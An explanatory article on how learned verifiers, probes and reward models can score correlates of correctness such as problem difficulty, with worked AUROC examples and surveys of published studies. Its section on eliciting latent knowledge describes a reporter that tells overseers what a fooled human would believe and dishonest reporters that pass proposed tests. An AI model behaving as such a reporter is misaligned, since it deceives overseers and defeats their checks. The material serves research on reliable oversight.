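# When a learned verifier reads a correlate of correctness instead of correctness

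## What learned verifiers are and how they are judged

A learned verifier is a model trained on labelled examples to score whether an answer, or a single step of reasoning, is correct. Researchers build verifiers because checking a language model's work by hand is slow and many questions have no automatic checker. They usually judge a verifier by its performance on held-out data, meaning problems not used in training, but this measure can be misleading.

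Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, used a public collection of attempts by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small open reasoning model, at 128 competition mathematics problems, with 256 attempts per problem. Bulut fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activations after only four tokens (words or fragments of words) of each attempt, to predict whether the attempt would end in the right answer. Given a right attempt and a wrong one drawn from across the problems, the classifier scored the right one higher about 85% of the time. When Bulut compared only attempts at the same problem, using the 22 problems with enough right and wrong attempts, the figure fell to 49.6%, about chance. The classifier had learned which problems the model tends to solve, and next to nothing about how a particular attempt was going. Classifiers fitted to one problem at a time did find some early signal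 in three of the 22 problems. In two of those three, the failing attempts were much shorter than the successful ones, as if the model had answered without reasoning first.

### Building a probe

Bulut's classifier is a probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as its input. To build one, a researcher first freezes the language model, so that its weights no longer change, and runs text through it. At every layer, and for every token, the model computes a vector of numbers called a hidden state. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, there are 32 layers and each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. The researcher picks a layer and a token position (or averages over several positions), keeps that vector $h$, and attaches a label $y$ to it, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. With perhaps a thousand labelled examples in hand, the last step is to fit a logistic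 regression:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The vector $w$ holds one weight for each number in $h$, and $b$ is a constant. The function $\sigma$ maps the sum to a number between 0 and 1, so that $p$ can serve as the probability that the label is 1. Fitting means choosing $w$ and $b$ to minimize the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of $-[y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)]$. Confident mistakes increase this loss the most. If the application needs a yes or a no, the developer adds a threshold on $p$.

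*Grounding Probes* (2026), a study of hallucination detection, gives the usual reason for using a linear probe. Such a probe can recover only what the hidden states already encode linearly, whereas a deeper network could compute the target itself, making it unclear whether the information was in the language model or in the probe. Linear probes also add little computation, since each score takes one dot product, under half a millisecond, after the language model's own pass. Some verifiers use more complex classifiers. Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies*, tried logistic regression among other classifiers and chose boosted decision trees, which performed best. Using a linear probe does not prevent the failure in Bulut's case, though, because a model may also encode a problem's difficulty linearly.

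### Building reward models and process reward models

A reward model is usually a whole language model with a small extra layer on top, which turns the final hidden state into a single score for a prompt and response. The commonest kind, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out, learns from comparisons. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and choose one, and training then minimises

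$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

where $r$ is the model's score. Only the difference between the two scores enters the loss, so a score of 3.2 means nothing by itself.

An outcome reward model learns from separately labelled responses, with no need for pairs. Training copies one label, right or wrong, onto every token of the response and applies the same cross-entropy loss as for a probe. Lambert notes that errors in the reasoning never enter this training, because the final answer alone fixes the label. The difference in data has a consequence that is easy to miss. When both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, the difficulty of the prompt is the same on both sides and cannot help to tell them apart. When each response carries its own label, difficulty helps a great deal. (Comparison data leave plenty of other correlates open, such as length and tone.)

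A process reward model scores each step of the reasoning. Its training data have a label at the end of every step, and the loss sums the cross-entropy over the steps, with each step scored given the prompt and the steps before it. People can label the steps, but this is expensive. A cheaper method is to cut a solution off after a given step, have a language model write several new continuations from there (rollouts), and count how many reach the right answer. Bulut describes a well-known version of this method, Math-Shepherd, whose main experiments label a step as good if any continuation succeeds. Such a label measures whether the model can still reach the right answer from that point, so a model that often corrects its own mistakes will produce good labels for bad steps.

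### What people use them for

The most direct use of a learned verifier is to choose among sampled answers. In *Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this by comparing how the model's hidden state changes over each attempt with the average change in past correct attempts and the average change in past incorrect ones. This raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 24, a set of competition math problems, from 56.7% with majority vote to 70.0%.

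A verifier can also be used to stop a model's reasoning early. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) probed the intermediate answers in long reasoning and stopped the model once the probe's confidence was high. This cut the number of tokens by up to 24% with no loss of accuracy.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed monitoring probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Google has since put probes of this kind into the public versions of its Gemini models. They detect misuse rather than correctness, but they are built the same way as correctness probes and have the same weakness. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until the team changed their design.

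The fourth use is as a reward in training. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on scores from probes, and the resulting system was 58% less likely to hallucinate, that is, to state false things as fact. That figure includes the effect of using the probes at run time to flag doubtful claims and pick the best of 32 proposed corrections. Only ten of the 58 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims without this help.

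### Outcome labels and local validity

The target property is what the verifier is supposed to detect, such as whether an answer is right, a statement is true or a step is valid. A correlate is a different feature that accompanies the target property in the training data. In Bulut's case, the target property was whether an attempt succeeded, and the correlate was how easy the problem was.

Much of the trouble starts with the outcome label, which records only whether a trace, the reasoning a model writes in one attempt, ended in the right answer. Piotrowski and colleagues train boosted trees on 80 hidden states per response, taken from five layers at each of the last sixteen tokens, and all 80 carry the same outcome label. They acknowledge that a right answer may rest on flawed reasoning but call this rare. Outcome labels may be good enough for a verifier that only has to rank final answers,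 but their usefulness for training one to judge steps depends on how rare such cases are.

A step verifier should detect local validity. *Outcome Is Not Verification*, an audit of probes on artificial reasoning problems, defines a step as valid if it is correct given the true state of the problem just before that step. Suppose a problem involves three boxes of four apples and then five more apples. A trace miscounts the apples in the boxes as 13, then writes 13 + 5 = 18. The second step's arithmetic is correct, but the step is invalid because the true count before it was 12. The step would pass if validity were defined relative to what the trace had already written. The audit's definition has the advantage that a program can compute validity from the problem alone.

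The same audit includes traces designed so that the outcome doesn't match the local validity of every step. Each arithmetic problem has seven steps: three lead to the answer, three are side calculations that don't affect it, and the last states the answer. If the side calculations contain errors, the answer is still right, so an outcome label marks all seven steps as correct, including the wrong ones. An error in the main calculation makes the outcome label mark all seven as incorrect, even though the side calculations are valid. A step verifier that fits the outcome labels perfectly would be wrong about local validity in both kinds of trace.

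### AUROC

Most studies of verifiers report their results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

If a verifier scores five attempts 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and only the second and fifth are wrong, there are six pairs of one right and one wrong attempt. The attempt at 0.9 scores higher than both wrong ones. The attempts at 0.6 and 0.4 each score higher than the one at 0.2 but lower than the one at 0.7. Four of the six pairs are therefore in the correct order, which gives an AUROC of 0.67. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't be used to tell whether a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being right, or where to put a threshold.

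The AUROC also depends on which attempts are paired. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the same AI agent tried two programming tasks ten times each. It solved the easy task nine times and the hard one once. A failure predictor that ignores what the agent does and gives every run its task's failure rate would score the easy runs 0.1 and the hard runs 0.9. The ten failed runs and ten successful ones form 100 pairs. In 81 of them, the failed run comes from the hard task and the successful run from the easy one, so the predictor orders them correctly. In 18, both runs come from the same task and tie, which counts as half. The predictor orders the remaining pair incorrectly. Its AUROC is therefore (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90, although within either task it is 0.5.

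The first figure is the pooled AUROC and the second the within-problem AUROC. Bulut writes the relation between them as

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem, and the "between" term covers the pairs from different problems. In the two-task example $\lambda$ is 0.18. In real benchmarks it is tiny. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found it below 0.07% in their collections of agent runs, so a monitor could go from useless to perfect at telling apart runs of the same task and the pooled figure would hardly move. A study that collects one attempt per problem has $\lambda = 0$, and its pooled AUROC contains no comparison within a problem at all.

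Some recent work reports both the pooled and the within-problem figures. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026), on verifiers for computer programs, treats the gap between them as the part of the pooled figure that comes from ranking problems against each other. The within-problem figure has drawbacks too, since it ignores every problem on which all attempts succeed or all fail, and it depends slightly on how the remaining problems are weighted. Bulut's probe scores 0.496 when each problem is weighted by its number of failures and 0.515 when weighted by its number of pairs, and neither is distinguishable from chance.

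The relevant figure depends on how the verifier is used. A high pooled AUROC is useful for deciding which problems should get more computing time, because that requires ranking problems. Picking the best of several answers to one question, or stopping a run that is going badly, requires within-problem information, possibly a lot of it. In one set of replayed coding runs, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimated that stopping failing runs early would have a net benefit only at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93. The early monitors they tested reached 0.50 to 0.55.

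### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, proposed that a regularity found in past statistics "will tend to collapse" when someone starts to use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *What Is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) stresses that the regularity may be real, rather than a fluke, and still depend on the conditions under which the data were collected.

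The law applies to learned verifiers at two points, the first being when a developer trains the verifier. Training adjusts the verifier's weights to predict a label that stands in for correctness, using whatever predicts that label in the training data. If most right answers come from easy problems, then ease is a real and useful predictor of the label. Bulut's pooled result was also real, but it held only when the comparison was across problems.

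The gap between the correlate and correctness matters again when someone optimises another model against the finished verifier. Lambert calls reward models "proxy objectives" for this reason. The optimisation can be light, as when a system samples 64 answers and keeps the one with the top score, or heavy, as when thousands of training updates push a model towards answers the verifier scores highly. Researchers have sorted the resulting failures into four kinds. The effect depends largely on whether the optimised model can change the correlate. The model cannot make a problem easier, so a verifier that relies on difficulty gives it little to exploit and little to learn from. But it can write longer or more assured answers, and if those score higher, training will make its answers longer or more assured.

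Prasad and colleagues argue that probes should be safer than full reward models at this second stage. A large reward model can fit a limited set of labels in many ways, some easy to exploit, while a small probe on a frozen model's features can fit them in far fewer. The argument holds for features that a probe would have to construct itself, but it is weaker for correlates of correctness that the frozen model already represents. Bulut's probe, a logistic regression on a frozen model, scored 0.849 by relying on such a correlate.

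## Why training can settle on a correlate

Bulut's probe did well on its own loss because difficulty predicted the labels well. Training can settle on a correlate like this for three reasons. The label may record something other than the target property, as an outcome label does for a step verifier. The label may be accurate, but a correlate may match it throughout the training data. Or the hidden state may not hold the property in a form the probe can read, which leaves only correlates to learn from. These problems need different remedies. Better labels, for example, won't help a probe attached to the wrong layer.

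### The label measures something else

Take all the training examples that share one hidden state $h$, and let $q$ be the fraction of them with label 1. If the verifier outputs $p$ for this hidden state, its average cross-entropy loss there is

$$L(p) = -q \log p - (1-q)\log(1-p), \qquad L'(p) = \frac{p-q}{p(1-p)}$$

The slope is negative when $p$ is below $q$ and positive when it is above, so the loss is smallest at $p = q$. Squared error leads to the same place. Its average is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$, with slope $2(p-q)$. Since $q$ is the expected label given the hidden state, both losses push the verifier towards

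$$p^*(h) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid h]$$

Only the label $Y$ and the hidden state $h$ appear in this formula. What the designer meant the label to stand for has no place in it. (A linear probe may be unable to reach this optimum, in which case training takes it to the linear probe with the smallest loss.)

Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, worked out the best score for a partial solution under outcome labels. When a language model writes several solutions to a problem that begin with the same steps, the best score for those steps is the fraction of those solutions that end in the right answer, even if one of the shared steps is wrong. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, prove a version that covers every strictly proper loss, meaning any loss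 whose expected value is lowest only when the verifier outputs the true probability. Their version also shows that copying one label onto every step gives longer traces more weight. A trace of 40 steps counts ten times as much in the average as a trace of four, so the scores lean towards whatever is typical of long traces.

Yu and colleagues regard all this as an advantage. They use the scores to guide a search, keeping the partial solutions most likely to reach a correct answer, and their 7-billion-parameter model reached 84.7% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The chance of eventual success is the right quantity for a search, but it becomes a problem when someone uses the same score to judge whether a step is correct.

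An invented set of 1,000 steps shows how large the error can be and how well it can hide:

| | Right final answer | Wrong final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Valid step | 450 | 50 |
| Invalid step | 50 | 450 |

A verifier that perfectly reads outcomes agrees with validity on 900 of these steps, for an accuracy of 90% and an AUROC of 0.90. It is wrong on all 100 steps where validity and outcome differ, which are the steps where a step verifier is useful, since checking the final answer would be enough for the rest. Training on outcome labels also favours this verifier over one that perfectly reads validity and nothing else. The outcome reader has zero loss, while the validity reader has an average loss of about 0.33 even with its best outputs, which are 0.9 for valid steps and 0.1 for invalid ones.

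By the same arithmetic, outcome labels do no harm if the hidden state holds validity and no further information about the outcome. Valid steps then score 0.9 and invalid steps 0.1, so a threshold at 0.5 separates them without error, even though a tenth of the labels are wrong about validity. Much therefore depends on whether validity or the outcome is easier to read from the hidden state.

In an early study, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), reward models trained only on outcome labels for grade-school problems seem to have learned to judge whether the steps were valid. Their verdicts agreed with human labels for the steps 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels only 77% of the time. According to the paper, recognising a correct step was easier for the reward model than working out the answer itself. Using such a model to select solutions also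 cut the share of right-answer solutions with faulty reasoning from 11.4% to 4.4%, which a model that judged only the final answer could not have done. The paper warns against generalising from this result, because wrong steps seldom lead to the right answer in these problems.

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) checked solutions with right answers by hand and found that the share containing a faulty step rose with problem difficulty. They also trained two process reward models from the same 7-billion-parameter base, one on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels and the other on step labels from human annotators. They tested both on 521 solutions with a right answer and a wrong step, drawn from four sets of problems. Averaged over the four sets, the rollout-trained model located the error in 3.8% of these cases and the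 human-trained model in 38.2%. Yet when each model picked the best of eight solutions on seven benchmarks, their average accuracies were 64.3% and 64.9%. Comparing the models only by the final answers they selected would have missed the difference in how well they located errors.

The two training sets differed in their solutions as well as their labels, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. Zhang and colleagues also ran a cleaner comparison that kept the same 860,000 solutions and changed only the labels. Replacing the rollout labels with a larger language model's verdicts on each step raised a combined score for finding errors and accepting sound solutions from 40.1 to 46.5, a much smaller difference than in the first comparison.

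### A correlate coincides with the property

Now suppose the labels are perfect. Let $v$ be +1 for a valid step and −1 for an invalid one, and let the hidden state contain just two numbers. Feature 1 equals $v$. Feature 2 tracks a correlate that happened to match validity in every training example, and it equals $10v$. A linear probe with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ reproduces $v$ whenever

$$w_1 + 10\,w_2 = 1$$

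Many pairs of weights satisfy this. The pair $(1, 0)$ reads only the property and the pair $(0, 1/10)$ reads only the correlate. The smallest weights, those with the lowest $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, are $(1/101,\ 10/101)$. With them the score on a training example is

$$\frac{1}{101}v + \frac{100}{101}v = v$$

so the correlate supplies 99% of it. If feature 2 is reversed while validity stays the same, the score becomes $-\tfrac{99}{101}v$. Every verdict is now wrong, from a probe that made no errors in training.

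Penalising large weights, as developers often do, can lead to this solution, but gradient descent also reaches it without a penalty if the weights start at zero. Each update adds a multiple of a training input, and every training input is either $(1, 10)$ or $(-1, -10)$, so the weights stay on the line through the origin and $(1, 10)$. The only point on that line that reproduces $v$ is the smallest-weights solution.

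When a linear probe can separate the training data perfectly, the weights of logistic regression tend towards the direction of the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) proves that this classifier can depend more on a correlate than on the property, even when the property predicts every label and the correlate doesn't. This happens when the correlate fails on only a small group of examples, its scale is large enough and the inputs have enough dimensions. The classifier then uses the correlate for most examples and noise in the inputs to fit the exceptions.

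The factor of 10 in the example is arbitrary. If a developer rescaled the features to vary equally, the smallest weights would be one half each, and reversing the correlate would produce a score of zero, so the verifier would give no verdict rather than a wrong one. But a hidden state may contain many correlates. If it contained nine, all on the same scale as the property, the property would supply a tenth of the score.

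*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes a feature's availability, which is how easily a network can extract and use it, from how well the feature predicts the label. Networks sometimes rely on the more available of two features even when it is the worse predictor.

The order in which a classifier learns features also matters. According to *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), once a classifier can fit most examples confidently with a correlate, the loss on them flattens and little gradient remains to teach it the intended feature. In logistic regression, an example's gradient is proportional to the gap between the score and the label. For a positive example, that gap is 0.5 with an untrained probe and 0.01 once the probe scores the example 0.99, so the gradient shrinks by a factor of 50. Examples on which the correlate fails still produce large gradients,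 but if there are few of them, a large classifier can overfit to them individually.

The usual remedy is to rebalance the training data so that the correlate no longer predicts the label. Causal reward models are one attempt at something similar for preference data. Rebalancing often requires the developer to know which correlate to look for, and a hidden state could contain many.

### Many probes fit the same labels

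A probe on Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 weights, and a developer may have only a thousand labelled examples. The weights can then change in at least 3,096 independent directions without altering any training score. Held-out examples can rule out a feature only if it differs from correctness on those examples. If they come from the same source as the training data, the correlate will usually match correctness there too.

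Redundancy in the hidden state makes this worse. If twenty of its numbers all equal $v$ throughout the training data, then twenty orthogonal probes, each reading a different number, are all perfectly accurate on that data. One of the numbers might encode validity and the other nineteen might encode things that go with it. The probes would still be equally accurate on any held-out data where all twenty numbers equal $v$.

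Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how far this happens in practice. They used images, where an object can be separated from its surroundings. For each of 148 kinds of object, such as horses, cars and buildings, they trained a linear probe on the activations of ResNet50, a standard image classifier, using 50 images that contained the object and 50 that didn't. All 148 probes fitted their training images perfectly.

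They then trained a second probe for each object using only images without that object. For horses, they ran the first probe on images without horses and collected 50 that it wrongly flagged. They labeled these false positives as horses and trained the second probe to tell them from other images without horses. On real images with and without the object, the first probes averaged 81% accuracy and the second probes 74%, where guessing would give 50%.

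The two probes also pointed in similar directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for orthogonal ones, averaged 0.62. For comparison, the ordinary probes for sinks and toilets, which tend to appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

An image that fools a horse probe may contain something that looks like a horse, so the second probe might have learned part of the concept and not just its usual surroundings. In a separate test in the same paper, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues examined the effect of surroundings directly by replacing the backgrounds of the test images with random ones. The standard probe's accuracy fell from 83% to 55%.

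Part of that fall could come from the artificial look of the edited images, or from the network's difficulty with an object in an odd place. A probe trained to respond to the region of the image that the object occupies is a useful control. It started much lower, at 63%, and fell only to 59%. So most of the standard probe's lead came from the background, but no linear probe in this experiment recognised the objects well without it. The standard probes did capture some of the concept. Moving the network's activations along the "dog" direction raised its predictions for dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with roughly 50% for unrelated classes.

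More training data helped the standard probes, since a larger sample contains more images with misleading backgrounds. It did not help probes built from the difference between the average positive and average negative activations. If 99 of 100 horse images show grass, one horse on a beach barely changes the average.

### The probe cannot read the property

A hidden state may lack the property, or hold it in a form that a linear probe can't use. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues consider this the easier failure to notice, because the probe's accuracy will be poor. That is true as long as the probe has no correlate to use instead.

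Suppose a step is valid when the number written in it and the number the problem requires are both odd or both even. Let the hidden state encode the parity of the written number as $a$ and that of the required number as $b$, each +1 or −1, without encoding whether they match. Validity is then the product $v = ab$. If all four combinations of $a$ and $b$ are equally common, neither alone carries any information about $v$. Logistic regression assigns zero weight to each and outputs 0.5 for every step, so the developer sees at once that something is wrong.

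Now add a third number $c$, a correlate that agrees with $v$ in 80% of the examples regardless of $a$ and $b$. Logistic regression puts all its weight on $c$ and reaches 80% accuracy. The result looks like a fairly good validity probe, and the developer has no reason to suspect that it ignores $a$ and $b$, which determine validity. A non-linear probe could learn to multiply $a$ by $b$, but it would then be computing validity itself.

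Something similar may explain Bulut's result. That early in an attempt, the hidden state contains information about the problem but may contain little about how the attempt will end.

A probe also can't read a quantity exactly at a given point if the text so far doesn't determine it. Subhnil and colleagues prove this for the highest chance of success that a failed trace has at any point from a given step onwards. If later steps can still change that maximum, no function of the earlier text returns its exact value, whatever the label or the loss. A probe can still estimate its average over similar traces. The researchers note that the theorem doesn't explain why most of their probes failed to beat a simple length rule at finding the step where a trace became unrecoverable. The problem and the steps so far do determine local validity, so if a probe fails to read it, the cause must be what the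 model represents or how the developer built and trained the probe.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case in which the correlate is the human labelers' judgment. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes a proposed plan and predicts what the security camera will show. The developers want to know whether the diamond will really be there, so they attach a reporter, a learned component that takes the predictor's internal state and answers questions about the vault. They train the reporter on situations simple enough for people to label with confidence.

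Two different reporters fit these labels. The direct translator finds whatever in the predictor's state represents the diamond and puts it into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and reports that. In the training situations the person is right, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss.

The direct translator and the human simulator disagree when a thief takes the diamond and leaves a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond still in place. The predictor has to represent the screen somehow to predict the video correctly. The direct translator therefore answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

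If some of the human labels are mistaken, the human simulator fits them better than an accurate reporter does, because it reproduces the mistakes. This is the $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid h]$ result again, with a person's verdict as $Y$. Better-informed judges, perhaps with AI assistants, would label more situations correctly. A reporter could still learn to predict these judges, and it would then fail on whatever deceives them.

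The main reply is that weight penalties, early stopping and similar methods favour simple solutions, and a direct translator looks simpler than a human simulator. The simulator needs a model of everything a person knows about vaults, thieves and cameras, and a way to reason from it, while the translator only has to find a few concepts that the predictor already represents.

Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample to this reply. The size of the human simulator depends on the human's picture of the world, which is fixed, while the size of the direct translator depends on the predictor's picture. If the predictor represents the vault as an enormous number of atoms, finding "the diamond" among them could take a more complicated function than simulating a person.

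Penalising computation time seems more promising to them, since the translator can reuse inferences the predictor has made, while the simulator must make its own. This also fails if the inferences needed for the training questions are easy, because simulation then takes a fixed amount of computation and translation may not. They leave open whether a suitably difficult training set could give the translator a lasting advantage.

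A different proposal penalises a reporter for relying on the last things the predictor computes, such as the finished video. But once the thief has tampered with the camera, it may already be certain that a person will believe the diamond is safe, while it is still uncertain whether the theft will succeed. The penalty pushes the reporter to answer early, which it could do by predicting the person's belief instead of whether the diamond is safe.

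The Alignment Research Center, which produced the report, then offered prizes for other solutions and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describes the main types of proposal and gives counterexamples to them. One idea was to reward a reporter whose answers vary with the predictor's state, because the human simulator gives the same answer for two different worlds that look alike on camera. But a dishonest reporter could pass this test by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick some world that fits the video.

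These counterexamples show that none of the penalties guarantees an honest reporter, but they don't show that dishonest reporters are likely. The centre wanted a method that works however the predictor represents the world, so it rejected a proposal if it could conceive of a single failure. Experiments are needed to find out how often training finds the honest reporter in actual language models.

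In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was Bob. In the addition task, for example, when the name was Bob, the models accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high. The researchers then trained linear probes on Alice's prompts, where the truth and the model's output coincide, so a probe could have learned either one. On Bob's prompts, where the two differ, the probes mostly followed the truth, especially in the middle layers.

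The best method recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. When the team trained it only on Alice's easy questions and tested it on Bob's hard ones, it recovered 75%, or an AUROC of nearly 0.8, against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. Results varied a good deal around the average, and on a set of science questions the same method recovered only 40%.

Mallen and colleagues also tried probes with random weights, using labelled examples only to decide which end of the direction should count as "true". Directions that separated the answers reasonably well were fairly common, and some followed the truth while others followed the model's output. Training here mostly picked directions that followed the truth, which is encouraging for the view that honest reporters are easier to learn. But the alternative in this experiment was the model's own answer,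 which came from a simple rule added by light fine-tuning. The models did not need to represent in detail what a human judge would believe, so it remains untested whether training would favour the direct translator over a full human simulator.

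## Probes that read how hard the problem is

It is easy to miss that a probe is reading difficulty instead of correctness, because such a probe still predicts success, often well. Two studies from 2025 show how good its results can look.

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang and colleagues studied models that reach several intermediate answers before settling on one. They split each trace at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and had a second language model extract and grade the answer in each piece. Then they trained a probe, a small classifier, on the hidden state at the end of each piece. Most AUROCs were above 0.7, and a 32-billion-parameter model's was above 0.9 on AIME problems. A probe trained on competition problems scored 0.83 on grade-school problems, about the same as a probe trained on grade-school problems. Zhang and colleagues concluded that reasoning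 models encode whether their answers are correct.

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) took the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. They averaged it separately over the questions the model went on to get right and those it got wrong, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. A question's score was its position along this direction.

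The team fitted the direction on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, for six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For the largest, Llama 3.3 70B, it reached an AUROC of 0.83 on other trivia questions. It also worked on topics it had not been fitted to, scoring 0.88 on questions about which country a city is in and 0.77 on questions about which country won an Olympic event. It did no better than chance on the word problems in GSM8K. The questions that some models answered with "I don't know" lay at the low end of the direction.

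A probe like this gives every attempt at a question the same score, so the score cannot reflect how an attempt is going. Its AUROCs on factual questions are still in the range that other researchers report for probes on the model's reasoning. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ, but it means an AUROC of about 0.8 is not enough to show that a probe detects whether an answer is correct.

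### Splitting the pooled figure

Counting pairs shows where a pooled AUROC comes from. Suppose problem $c$ has $R_c$ right attempts and $W_c$ wrong ones. Pooling pairs every right attempt in the collection with every wrong one, which makes $(\sum_c R_c)(\sum_c W_c)$ pairs. In $\sum_c R_c W_c$ of them, both attempts are at the same problem, so the share of same-problem pairs is

$$\lambda = \frac{\sum_c R_c W_c}{\left(\sum_c R_c\right)\left(\sum_c W_c\right)}$$

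The pooled AUROC is an average over all these pairs, so it equals the weighted sum of the average over same-problem pairs and the average over the remaining pairs, with each weighted by its share of all pairs. This is the relation from Bulut given earlier.

With one attempt per problem, each problem has either $R_c = 0$ or $W_c = 0$, so every product $R_c W_c$ is zero and $\lambda = 0$.

The pooled figure can reveal little even when $\lambda$ is above zero, as an invented example similar to the earlier two-task one shows. A model makes ten attempts at each of 100 problems. It gets nine attempts right on each of 50 easy problems and one right on each of 50 hard problems. This gives 500 right attempts and 500 wrong ones, which form 250,000 pairs of one right and one wrong attempt. A verifier scores every attempt at an easy problem 1 and every attempt at a hard problem 0.

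| Right attempt | Wrong attempt | Pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | Hard problem | 202,500 | Correct order |
| Easy problem | Easy problem | 22,500 | Tie |
| Hard problem | Hard problem | 22,500 | Tie |
| Hard problem | Easy problem | 2,500 | Wrong order |

The pooled AUROC is 0.81 + 0.18/2 = 0.90, while the within-problem AUROC is 0.5. If a developer uses this verifier to pick one of the ten attempts at each problem, all ten get the same score, so the choice is random. The chosen answer is right 90% of the time on easy problems and 10% of the time on hard ones, or 50% overall.

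A different verifier could order the attempts at each problem perfectly but still compare different problems by difficulty alone. (It could give each problem its own tiny offset and add a still smaller bonus for right answers.) This verifier would pick a right answer every time. Only 900 of the 250,000 pairs are same-problem pairs, so $\lambda$ is 0.0036 and the pooled AUROC would rise from 0.900 to 0.902. Selection accuracy would double, but the pooled AUROC would still round to 0.90.

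### Predicting success without reading the attempt

Real collections of attempts are less tidy, so Bulut used public data to measure how well a problem's difficulty alone predicts whether a solution is correct. Bulut took 192,315 solutions to 91,573 mathematics problems by DeepSeek-R1, a large open reasoning model, and scored each by the share of the model's other solutions to the same problem that were right. For 92% of the problems, the model had only one other solution, so the score was whether that solution was right. The score reached an AUROC of 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 reported for published probes of reasoning models. On a set of graduate-level science questions, with 256 attempts each by Llama 3.3 70B, the same score reached 0.917.

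This score does worse than chance at comparing attempts at the same problem. If nine of ten attempts succeed, each right attempt has eight successes among the other nine, while the wrong attempt has nine. The wrong attempt therefore always scores higher, and the within-problem AUROC is exactly 0. The AUROC pooled across problems is still high. Bulut's result shows that difficulty could account for AUROCs as high as the published ones, but it doesn't prove that any particular probe reads difficulty.

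Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found the same with AI agents. On a large set of coding runs, a predictor given only how often each model failed each task reached an AUROC of 0.945. On another benchmark, with 17 models and tasks from ten domains, the failure rate in a model's other runs of the same task gave 0.894. Features of the run itself gave 0.726, and adding them to the failure rate raised its AUROC only from 0.894 to 0.923.

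A developer may not have the other attempts needed to calculate a failure rate. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) measured how well the wording of a question alone predicts whether a model will answer it correctly. They took a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, which holds little factual knowledge, and trained a classifier on its output to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. The classifier had no access to Llama's hidden states. They call its performance the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE). On six sets of factual questions, the AQE ranged from an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.83.

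The highest AQE, 0.826, came from the ParaRel dataset, where Llama's success rate varied greatly between subjects, so a classifier could do well by recognising the subject. A probe on Llama's hidden states scored 0.888, only 0.06 higher. When Seo and colleagues regrouped the data so that no subject appeared in both training and test questions, the AQE fell to 0.576 and the probe's score to 0.703, which widened the gap to 0.13.

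Seo and colleagues interpret the wider gap as a sign that the probe relies more on the model's own knowledge once the shortcut is gone. But an AUROC can't exceed 1, so a high baseline leaves less room for a gap. Before the regrouping, the probe covered about 35% of the distance from the AQE to a perfect score, and afterwards about 30%. By that measure, the hidden state's contribution hardly changed.

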